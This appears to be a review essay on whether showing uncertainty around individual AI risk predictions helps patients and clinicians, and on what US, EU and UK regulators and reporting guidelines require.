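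In an online experiment reported in *Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates* (2011), Han, Klein and colleagues gave 240 adults aged 40 or over a hypothetical personal risk of colorectal cancer, either as a single number or with a confidence interval. The interval made people more worried about cancer, especially if they were naturally less optimistic or saw the range in words rather than in a picture. In a second experiment, with more detailed presentations, words and pictures had similar effects. The risks were hypothetical, and greater worry does not show that people would make worse decisions.

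This reaction is an example of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones with the same mean. This preference violates expected utility theory, but a patient may still have it. A doctor who shows an interval may therefore change the patient's choice even though the mean risk is the same, and it is debatable whether the patient is then better informed or only more anxious.

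Riley and colleagues give the example of two men who each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the upper limit and ask for more information. Their decision thresholds could explain much of the difference, because the younger man has more to gain from early treatment. The estimate of 0.005 may also be misleading. If the log odds are roughly normally distributed between those limits, the mean risk is about 0.02, four times the estimate the men receive. A doctor who replaced 0.005 with the mean would account for the plausible high risks without having to explain an interval.

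Sadatsafavi and Riley say that patients and clinicians can generally understand a full uncertainty distribution with minimal training. The 2025 paper, with Riley as lead author, is more cautious and recommends against showing uncertainty to every patient by default. It favours having the information available and adapting the conversation to the patient. A doctor could then tell patients who ask how reliable an estimate is, without presenting a second layer of uncertainty to those who do not want it or have no treatment choice to make.

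## What clinicians do when they are shown uncertainty

The argument that only the mean risk should guide treatment assumes an ideal decision-maker, but a busy doctor may overlook an interval or stop trusting a useful model after seeing a wide one. Displaying uncertainty helps a patient only if the clinician notices it, relies on the model more appropriately as a result, and makes a decision that improves the patient's health. Most experiments have tested reliance, using written cases or images on a screen. They have usually displayed a prediction set or a confidence score, and hardly any have displayed an interval around a risk.

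Relying on advice appropriately means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both among 46 physicians, who answered clinical questions with and without advice from a language model. Physicians who were wrong on their own adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right on their own resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. When the advice came with a supporting citation, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Citations made the physicians more trusting without helping them tell good advice from bad. Displaying uncertainty could instead make clinicians reject more advice, both correct and incorrect.

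### What clinicians ask for

In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital. They discussed a model, not yet in use, that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes from heart rate, oxygen saturation and other monitor readings. The clinicians said they would reassess a patient whenever the estimated risk rose, however uncertain the estimate was. They cared more about the source of the uncertainty, such as a loose sensor, than about its size, and all five wanted to know which measurements had changed the estimate.

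The clinicians also compared three sketches of the display. All five initially preferred the plainest, which gave the risk and its error, but it mostly led them to discuss only the risk. A second sketch, which used size to mark where uncertainty was low, led all five to discuss the uncertainty, although two found it unintuitive. The third used fading colour, which reminded them of a faulty monitor and made them distrust the predictions. Clinicians may therefore prefer a display that does not prompt them to consider uncertainty.

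*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* found that understanding the model's confidence and uncertainty was central to how clinicians came to trust it. The participants were cautiously positive about AI from the start, and the study notes that sceptics might have judged the same features more critically. Clinicians may also come to trust a model more without getting better at judging when to trust it.

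### Thirty pharmacists and a histogram

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 American pharmacists compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and decide whether to accept or reject each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. For 15 of them, the advice was a set of ticks and crosses showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the probabilities from 50 runs of the model with Monte Carlo dropout. A tall green peak meant the runs agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant they did not.

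The software normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images so that it gave the wrong advice on 18 of the 100 bottles. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Bottle and AI advice | Bottles per person | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly filled, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correctly filled, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
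| Misfilled, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a misfilled bottle. They base this on the 83.3% and 76.7% in the fourth row. Each group had 15 pharmacists who made only two of these decisions each, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. One pharmacist who accepted both bottles could account for the whole difference, so these data hardly support the conclusion.

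Across all the bottles, pharmacists who saw the histogram resisted wrong advice about 86% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw plain advice. But they also followed correct advice less often, 95% of the time compared with 97%. Because most of the advice was correct, the histogram group made more errors overall.

However, the group with the histogram accepted about 16 fewer misfilled bottles but rejected about 34 more correct ones, out of 1,500 decisions in each group (calculated from the percentages). Lester and colleagues argue that an unnecessary double-check is much less harmful than giving a patient the wrong drug. If so, the histogram might be worthwhile despite the lower accuracy.

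The balance would be different in a pharmacy, where misfilled bottles are much rarer than in the experiment (24%). If 20 bottles in 1,000 were misfilled, the AI's advice was always right, and pharmacists responded as they did in the experiment, then with the histogram they would catch about one more misfilled bottle and reject about 50 more correct ones. That could still be worthwhile if each extra check took a few seconds.

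The pharmacists who saw the histogram also decided faster in all four situations. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a bottle, for example, they took 7.6 seconds rather than 9.3. But different pharmacists saw each display, and those who saw the histogram were about seven years younger on average. One of them had more than 20 years' experience, compared with five in the other group. With so few participants, these differences could explain some of the gap in speed.

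### Did the pharmacists notice the histogram?

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eyes. The pharmacists looked at the histogram first in 5% of the trials that included it and last in 51%. When they looked at it, they typically spent about a quarter of a second on it. Pharmacists who had the histogram also spent longer looking at the photograph of the filled bottle (a median of 0.92 seconds) than those with plain advice (0.80 seconds).

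The pharmacists noticed the histogram, and many looked at it just before deciding, but their eye movements cannot show whether they understood it. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the extra time they spent looking at the photograph may reflect confusion or second-guessing, but it could equally reflect a sensible check of doubtful advice.

The two papers come from the same research team and trial but favour different displays. Tsai and colleagues prefer the plain ticks and crosses because the histogram may overload users, while Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram as a safeguard. The trial is too small to show which display is better.

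### Confidence scores in breast imaging

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked without help, then saw the AI's diagnosis alone, and later also saw its probability for each class. In this study, a prediction counted as low-confidence if its highest probability was below 90%. The AI was correct about 81% of the time.

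Low-confidence advice reduced agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale and trust by 0.16 points, compared with advice that had no score. The clinicians also took longer to decide, so they had evidently noticed the low scores and become more cautious. High scores did not clearly raise trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust.

The paper also reports that high scores slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and attributes this to overreliance. The published figures are hard to reconcile. High scores lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.020), while low scores lowered it by 8.7 points, which was not (p = 0.675). These figures imply standard errors of about 0.6 points for high scores and 21 points for low scores, but the two standard errors are nearly equal for every other outcome in the study.

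The standard errors would be nearly equal here too, at about 3.7 points, if either the two effects or the two p-values were swapped in the table. Swapped effects would mean that high scores reduced accuracy by 8.7 points, while swapped p-values would mean that the significant reduction came with low scores. The study is therefore weak evidence that high confidence scores cause harm.

Even with corrected figures, the study's design would leave doubts. Every clinician went through the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue could affect the comparison. The images on which the AI had low confidence were also probably harder for the clinicians, which would lower their accuracy whether or not they saw the confidence score.

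*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) gives a small example of overreliance despite an uncertainty score. Experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty score, and they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions in the study had low uncertainty scores, so agreeing with them may have been a reasonable response to the score. The experts always saw the score before they responded, so the result cannot show whether they would have agreed more often without it.

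### Prediction sets for cardiologists and lay people

A prediction set gives a clinician alternatives to consider and shows how uncertain the prediction is. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) studied 62 cardiologists interpreting electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each recording, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses.

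Showing cardiologists sets of possible answers instead of single answers improved their diagnostic accuracy, especially in complex cases and among those with less than ten years' experience. The effect sizes were 0.53 and 0.67, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist shown sets did better than about 70% of those shown single answers. For the less experienced cardiologists, the figure is about 75%. Adding written explanations of the advice improved accuracy further, with an effect size of 0.62.

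This is the most encouraging result with clinicians, but it comes from a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which researchers simulate the system that participants believe they are using. A real system's sets might be longer or omit the right diagnosis more often. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of seeing alternatives from that of knowing how uncertain the model is, so a cardiologist might do just as well with a fixed list of the three most likely diagnoses.

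*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) separated the two benefits in a preregistered randomised trial, but with lay people. The researchers recruited 450 people online for three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in a comment, and classifying names in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

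People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. The sets were also shorter on average, and people benefited most when a set contained only one answer. With a less efficient method that produced longer sets, accuracy in the emotion task fell to 56.9%. Sets clearly saved time in only one of the three tasks.

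The model's best guess was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task. People with sets would have done better by always accepting that guess, but the display did not identify it. People with sets also did worse than the model at classifying names. They beat the model only in the photograph task, even though they saw each photograph for less than a quarter of a second. So even when a model improves people's accuracy, they may still be less accurate than the model alone.

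Results from lay people may not carry over to clinicians, who know more and so are better able to challenge a model. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study of skin disease in which AI explanations affected the two groups differently. Lay people became more accurate with every type of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. The groups also had different tasks, with lay people judging whether moles were cancerous and clinicians listing possible diagnoses.

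### When the software gives no answer

Abstention, in which a model withholds its prediction, is the bluntest way to communicate uncertainty. Estimates of its benefits usually assume that clinicians who receive no prediction decide as they would without the model. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician reviewed nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing, and chose treatments.

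The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. The model was only 10% accurate on the 28 predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold. The table gives the results for those diagnoses.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
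| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when the condition was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the accuracy that clinicians had lost by seeing them. But clinicians then missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more needed treatments than when they worked alone. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

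Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Everyone in the abstention group had first confirmed that they understood what the abstention message meant, so a brief explanation may not be enough. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, so they noticed the message.

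The trial's results for abstention are probably close to the best achievable, because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong. A real model would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold correct ones more often. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the differences.

Wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy more among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (21 percentage points) than among physicians (6 points), but Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test this difference statistically.

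### A traffic light for a language model

A newer randomised trial combined two kinds of warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Errors in half the recommendations make this a hard test, but they also make any useful warning look more valuable than it would with a more reliable system.

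The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light-style accuracy rating for each case, averaged from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the group shown the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

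This is good evidence that case-by-case warnings can improve physicians' reasoning when some of the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result does not show which part helped. The rating also came from other models, which made it an independent check on the advice. A bootstrap interval provides no such check, so it would miss many errors that other models could detect.

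### Ranges around a probability

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a completed test of intervals, although its participants were lay people. In the first experiment, 445 people made yes/no predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some had no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw both the prediction and the AI's probability.

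Showing people the AI's prediction alone greatly improved their accuracy, and adding the probability produced a small further gain that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Few people did better than the AI, with 2 of 150 doing so when shown the prediction alone and 7 of 148 when also shown the probability. Clinical prediction models already report a probability, so their users have the information that produced this gain.

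The second experiment, with 600 people, tested whether showing a range of probabilities was better than showing a single one. Half the participants saw one probability and half saw a distribution, either as a range on a dial or as a pattern of dots. The researchers found no meaningful difference in accuracy (p = 0.60), although they had predicted that the distributions would help. Participants who saw distributions were also no better at judging when their own answers were right.

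This agrees with the argument that a range adds little to a yes/no decision once the decision-maker has a good single estimate. However, the ranges came from making small random changes to each case's details, and did not show how much the estimate depended on the training sample. Marusich and colleagues also used the known answers to check that their uncertainty estimates were good, which a hospital could not do for a new patient. They warn that poorer estimates might not help people.

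Of the displays tested with clinicians, the histogram shown to pharmacists is the closest to an interval, because it showed how a predicted probability varied between runs. But a pharmacist can check the AI's answer by looking at the pills, while a doctor has no comparable way to check an estimated risk of 0.3.

*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a trial planned there in which about 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will each review eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will estimate the probability of five diagnoses, see simulated AI predictions, and then revise their estimates. Only some of the predictions will include a 95% confidence interval. The predictions will be deliberately misleading in half the cases each person sees.

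The trial will also test another way of presenting the AI's output, in which the software combines the AI's evidence with the clinician's own first estimate and shows an updated probability, for example a change from 45% to 72%. Every participant will see both presentations, each with and without intervals. The main outcome is diagnostic accuracy, and a secondary analysis will examine whether intervals help clinicians recover from misleading predictions.

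*Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, lists planned margins of about 12 to 15 percentage points on each side for accurate predictions and about 18 to 23 for misleading ones. A participant who noticed the pattern could identify the misleading predictions from the width alone, which is rarely possible with real intervals.

A positive result would therefore show that clinicians can use intervals that reliably identify bad predictions, but most intervals do not do this. A negative result would be more informative, since it would suggest that clinicians do not benefit even under favourable conditions. The trial has not reported results. It was registered to run from February to December 2026, but UCSF still lists it as "not yet accepting patients".

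### Do patients benefit?

The wider research on AI advice also measures clinicians' responses rather than patients' health. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies for their review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They examined clinicians' attitudes to AI, their acceptance of its recommendations, and their performance when using it, but not patients' later health.

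The review found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, though studies disagreed. This fits the finding that prediction sets helped less experienced cardiologists more. Explanations could increase trust, but they could also lead clinicians to accept wrong recommendations. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust" instead of more trust. That is also a reasonable standard for displays of uncertainty.

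None of the experiments with pharmacists, cardiologists, breast imaging specialists or hospital clinicians took place in routine care or followed patients afterwards. Participants worked through a short series of cases, often with far more AI errors than they would see in practice. A doctor who sees an interval beside every predicted risk for a year might start ignoring the intervals. Doctors might also respond to wide intervals by ordering more tests, which could help some patients and expose others to unnecessary procedures.

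It would be hard to show that intervals benefit patients, even if they do. In Sadatsafavi and colleagues' heart attack example, knowing everyone's correct risk would lead to only about five more patients per 10,000 being treated correctly, and an interval provides much less information than the correct risk. Even if treatment saved all five, a trial would need millions of patients to detect the difference. A hospital could more easily test whether showing intervals changes how often doctors treat, order tests or override the model, particularly for patients whose estimated risk is close to the decision threshold.

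## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Companies and researchers have little incentive to reveal how unstable a model's risk estimates are unless a regulator or journal asks. Several regulators and guideline groups ask for confidence intervals around performance measures, which show how precisely a study measured a model's average accuracy. But none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires an uncertainty interval around each patient's risk.

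Some of these documents are laws, such as the EU's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act. Others are guidance that explains how a regulator expects to apply the law, though a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Journal editors and reviewers can require researchers to follow the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI and the bias tool PROBAST+AI, but these standards for research papers are not legally binding. The most detailed text on AI devices is the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

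| Document | Force | Interval around average performance | Uncertainty about one patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Non-binding | Yes, for every performance estimate | Repeatability of outputs, but no interval |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Non-binding | No | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Law | Not mentioned | "Limits of accuracy", with no definition for risks |
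| EU AI Act | Law, not yet applicable to devices | Accuracy figures, without intervals | Help with interpreting outputs, but no interval |
| US certification rule for health records | Law | Performance figures, without intervals | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Journal standard | Yes | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Tool for reviewers | Not as a separate question | No |

### The FDA draft on AI devices

FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and had not finalised it by October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the B-list, which covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2 October 2026) reported that finalising the draft had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The final version will not bind companies. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something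 is recommended but not required.

The draft covers what a company should include when it applies to sell a device. For the labelling, FDA suggests measures such as the AUROC, sensitivity (the share of ill patients the device detects) and positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct). It adds that "all performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals". Companies should also report performance by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment.

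A fictitious example in the draft shows how FDA uses these intervals. A neural network screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X", and the company tests it on 25,000 patients, 5,000 of whom have the disease. Before the test, the company commits to two goals for the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval, at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value. The device meets both, with a sensitivity of 84% (82.9% to 85%) and a positive predictive value of 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%). If the company had tested only 250 patients, with the same percentages, the interval for the positive predictive value would run from about 44% to 66%, and the device would fail because it missed the second goal.

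The rule protects patients from a device that did well by luck in a small test. The intervals cannot be used to detect instability, because their width depends on the number of patients in the evaluation dataset. The company trained the network on 30,000 patients, but a network trained on 300 could have equally narrow intervals if the company tested it on the same 25,000.

The interval of 54.1% to 56.4% describes everyone who tests positive as a group, not a particular patient. The network presumably gives some of them a probability just above its cutoff and others a probability close to 1, but the device shows both the same message, "Presence of Disease X", with advice to seek further evaluation. Its other two outputs are that the disease is unlikely and that the recording failed a quality check. The device never shows clinicians a probability, so it can't show them an uncertainty interval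 around one.

Performance intervals are more informative for small groups. In FDA's example, 75 people in the test data (0.3%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If a fifth of them had the disease, the sensitivity of 83.6% would be based on about 15 patients, and its interval would run from roughly 59% to 95%. The example has placeholders for the subgroup intervals, which FDA tells companies to fill in.

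### Measuring the same patient twice

The draft comes closest to addressing patient-level uncertainty in its section on performance validation. FDA says that information on "the uncertainty of device outputs" is important because it helps the agency's reviewers interpret those outputs, and suggests that companies provide it through repeatability and reproducibility studies. These studies measure the same patient several times, either with the same operator and device (repeatability) or with different operators or devices (reproducibility). The company then reports how much the output varies for each patient, for example as the standard deviation of a probability score.

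Reproducibility studies measure how much a prediction changes when a different doctor scores the same patient. A bootstrap interval omits this variation because it comes from retraining the model on resampled records. In the CRASH example, the 26-year-old's risk was 0.24 with a coma score of 11, but the calculator would return 0.31 if a second doctor scored the same patient at 10.

A finished logistic regression always gives the same risk for the same inputs, however few patients its developer trained it on. A model trained on 100 patients could therefore do perfectly in a repeatability study, even if training it on a different 100 patients would have produced a very different risk. The FDA's recommendation covers part of applicability uncertainty and leaves out estimation uncertainty.

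The draft also asks companies to include, where applicable, "a description of the statistical confidence level of predictions" in the public summary of their application. This could mean an interval or a confidence score for each patient, or the usual intervals around measures of average performance. FDA's example summary includes only intervals around average performance. The example model card, a short fact sheet about the device, also lists accuracy with 95% confidence intervals and the reproducibility of outputs.

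Some of the FDA's other advice uses written warnings to address uncertainty about individual patients. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the labelling could mention this so that doctors are careful when the device suggests that diagnosis. The completed model card includes a similar note that only 10% of the patients in the development and test data were under 40. A doctor has to remember such a warning and recognise when it applies, whereas an interval would widen automatically for patients from these poorly represented groups.

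FDA also sees a problem with devices that decline to answer. It compares two hypothetical skin disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as low-quality. That app will look more accurate because many of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases. FDA advises companies to report the share of rejected cases and to recalculate performance as if the model had got all of them wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, withholding the 200 hardest cases cut the error rate to 4%, but it would be 23% under FDA's worst-case calculation.

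A company that chose to display an interval would need to show that it helped. In its appendices on transparency and usability, FDA warns that extra information can reduce understanding, and that poorly designed explanations or visualisations could "significantly mislead users". It recommends testing them with the device's intended users. It also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. That caution would apply to a wide interval shown beside an unreliable estimate.

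### Risk calculators outside device review

Many clinical prediction models never reach this stage. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The law sets four conditions, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance:

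1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

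According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, software that produced a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition under FDA's 2022 guidance, which stated that such a score was a specific output rather than a recommendation. The 2026 version omits that statement. FDA still holds that software with a single specific output fails the third condition, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

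One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. The agency would continue to regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

This policy is less secure for companies than a legal exclusion. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, point out that FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and could adopt a different policy under another administration. They also note that the agency does not define when only one option is clinically appropriate.

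For software covered by the policy, no FDA reviewer examines the evidence before doctors start using it, and the draft's advice on confidence intervals has no practical effect. The fourth condition still encourages some disclosure. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give, among other things, the intended patients, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A developer could provide all of this without reporting a confidence interval.

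The policy therefore removes scrutiny from some of the models for which intervals are easiest to produce. Long-term cardiovascular calculators are usually regressions with few predictors, so their developers could calculate an interval for each patient from the covariance matrix. Pate and colleagues found that risk estimates from such models can be unstable even with 10,000 women in the training sample.

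### False confidence in generative AI

Generative AI makes uncertainty about individual cases harder to ignore because it can express confidence in words. At a November 2024 meeting, the FDA's digital health advisers wanted companies' applications to include uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026. The agency does not consider it guidance, even in draft, and it proposes no change of policy. Comments were due by 19 October 2026.

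Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten areas in which companies might test a generative AI device before sale. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and in this area FDA would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another covers robustness, including whether the device gives the same answer when someone repeats or rephrases a question.

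A test of this kind produces an average, such as the share of cases in which the software was wrongly confident. But software can pass only by expressing doubt in the right cases, so the proposal comes closer to addressing uncertainty about individual patients than the 2025 draft does. The software would not necessarily have to express that doubt as a number, and a chatbot might pass by advising the user to consult a specialist.

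FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept greater uncertainty before sale about the benefits and risks of a device as a whole, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper would not bring cardiovascular calculators back under review either. It gives a cardiovascular risk score as an example of information that does not direct anyone to act, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that FDA's decision support policy is unchanged.

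### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and is binding. It places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs approval from an independent body. Manufacturers of diagnostic and measuring devices must make sure their devices are accurate and precise enough, and state the "limits of accuracy".

A thermometer's "limits of accuracy" have a clear meaning for each patient. A limit of 0.1°C applies to every reading, and a laboratory can check it against a better thermometer. An estimated risk of 0.3 cannot be checked this way for an individual patient, who will either have the outcome or not. The regulation does not specify how to state limits of accuracy for a probability, so a manufacturer could reasonably report average performance figures.

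The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need independent approval. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for specific groups of people and give users information that helps them interpret the output. The Act does not mention confidence intervals. Providers could include an uncertainty interval to help users interpret a predicted risk, but they can choose another method.

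These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older EU directives and also require manufacturers to state limits of accuracy for devices with a measuring function. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the regulations, has been exploring AI through its AI Airlock programme. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* describes a workshop on language models that invent information. Participants recommended that official guidance cover errors and inaccuracies specific to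 AI. Such guidance could address uncertainty about individual outputs, but the recommendation does not bind manufacturers.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. Its evidence standards framework for digital technology, which has covered AI since 2022, is voluntary and focuses on whether a product works in practice and is worth its cost. NICE's guideline on cardiovascular disease comes closer to addressing uncertainty for individual patients. It recommends the QRISK3 calculator and advises doctors that any such tool gives only an approximate risk. This warning is the same for every patient, including those whose estimates are much less certain than usual.

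### Prediction models in health records

American hospitals often get prediction models through their electronic health record software. A separate federal regulation covers these models, whether or not FDA treats them as devices. Since January 2025, it has required companies that want government certification for their record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid reductions in some Medicare payments.

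The 31 items include the tool's intended use, its training data, how the developer checked it for fairness, and measures of its performance in test data and in outside data. A hospital can see whether anyone has tested the tool on patients elsewhere. The rule does not require confidence intervals around the performance figures or information about how uncertain a patient's predicted risk is. The information provided is also the same for every patient.

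In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing even these requirements as part of a wider reduction in certification rules. Developers could still publish the information, but certification would no longer depend on it.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Journals ask for more statistical detail than most regulators do. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. Its item on results calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Authors should also explain how they chose the sample size and justify it, describe every step of building the model, and discuss how overfitting and a small sample might affect the findings.

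TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard and sets no minimum sample size. Researchers who trained a model on 100 patients could comply by explaining that no more patients were available. The checklist does not specifically include an instability plot or intervals around individual risks.

Under the guideline's item on the model, authors should give enough detail for other people to calculate predictions for new patients, but they don't have to report the covariance matrix or bootstrap models needed to calculate an interval. They can therefore follow the guideline fully and still leave readers unable to work out how uncertain any prediction is.

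Moons, Damen and colleagues published PROBAST+AI in 2025 as a tool for judging studies of clinical prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers use it to consider whether the sample was large enough and whether the researchers dealt with overfitting. A study with 100 patients could satisfy the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline and still get a poor rating under PROBAST+AI.

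Both questions relate to instability, but neither requires measuring it. The tool has no separate question about how much a patient's predicted risk might vary if the model were developed on a different sample. Riley and colleagues want reviewers to treat very uncertain individual risks as a sign of bias, but this would require results that most authors do not report and TRIPOD+AI does not call for.

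### Should regulators require patient-level intervals?

Only the developer can easily produce the intervals, which is one argument for requiring them. A hospital can test a model's calibration on its own patients, but it usually has neither the development dataset nor the bootstrap models. For a regression, releasing the covariance matrix would take the developer little effort. Regulators already expect manufacturers of measuring devices to state how far a reading can be trusted, and it is inconsistent to expect less of software whose output may decide whether someone has surgery.

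A requirement would also help with a weakness of average figures. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* argues that a device can do well in testing and then fail on patients whose images differ from those used to develop it. The institute, an American think tank, considers certification and reviews of the training data poorly suited to the individual patient. An uncertainty interval could help when a patient is unusual in ways that the model's inputs capture, but it would miss other differences, such as a new type of scanner.

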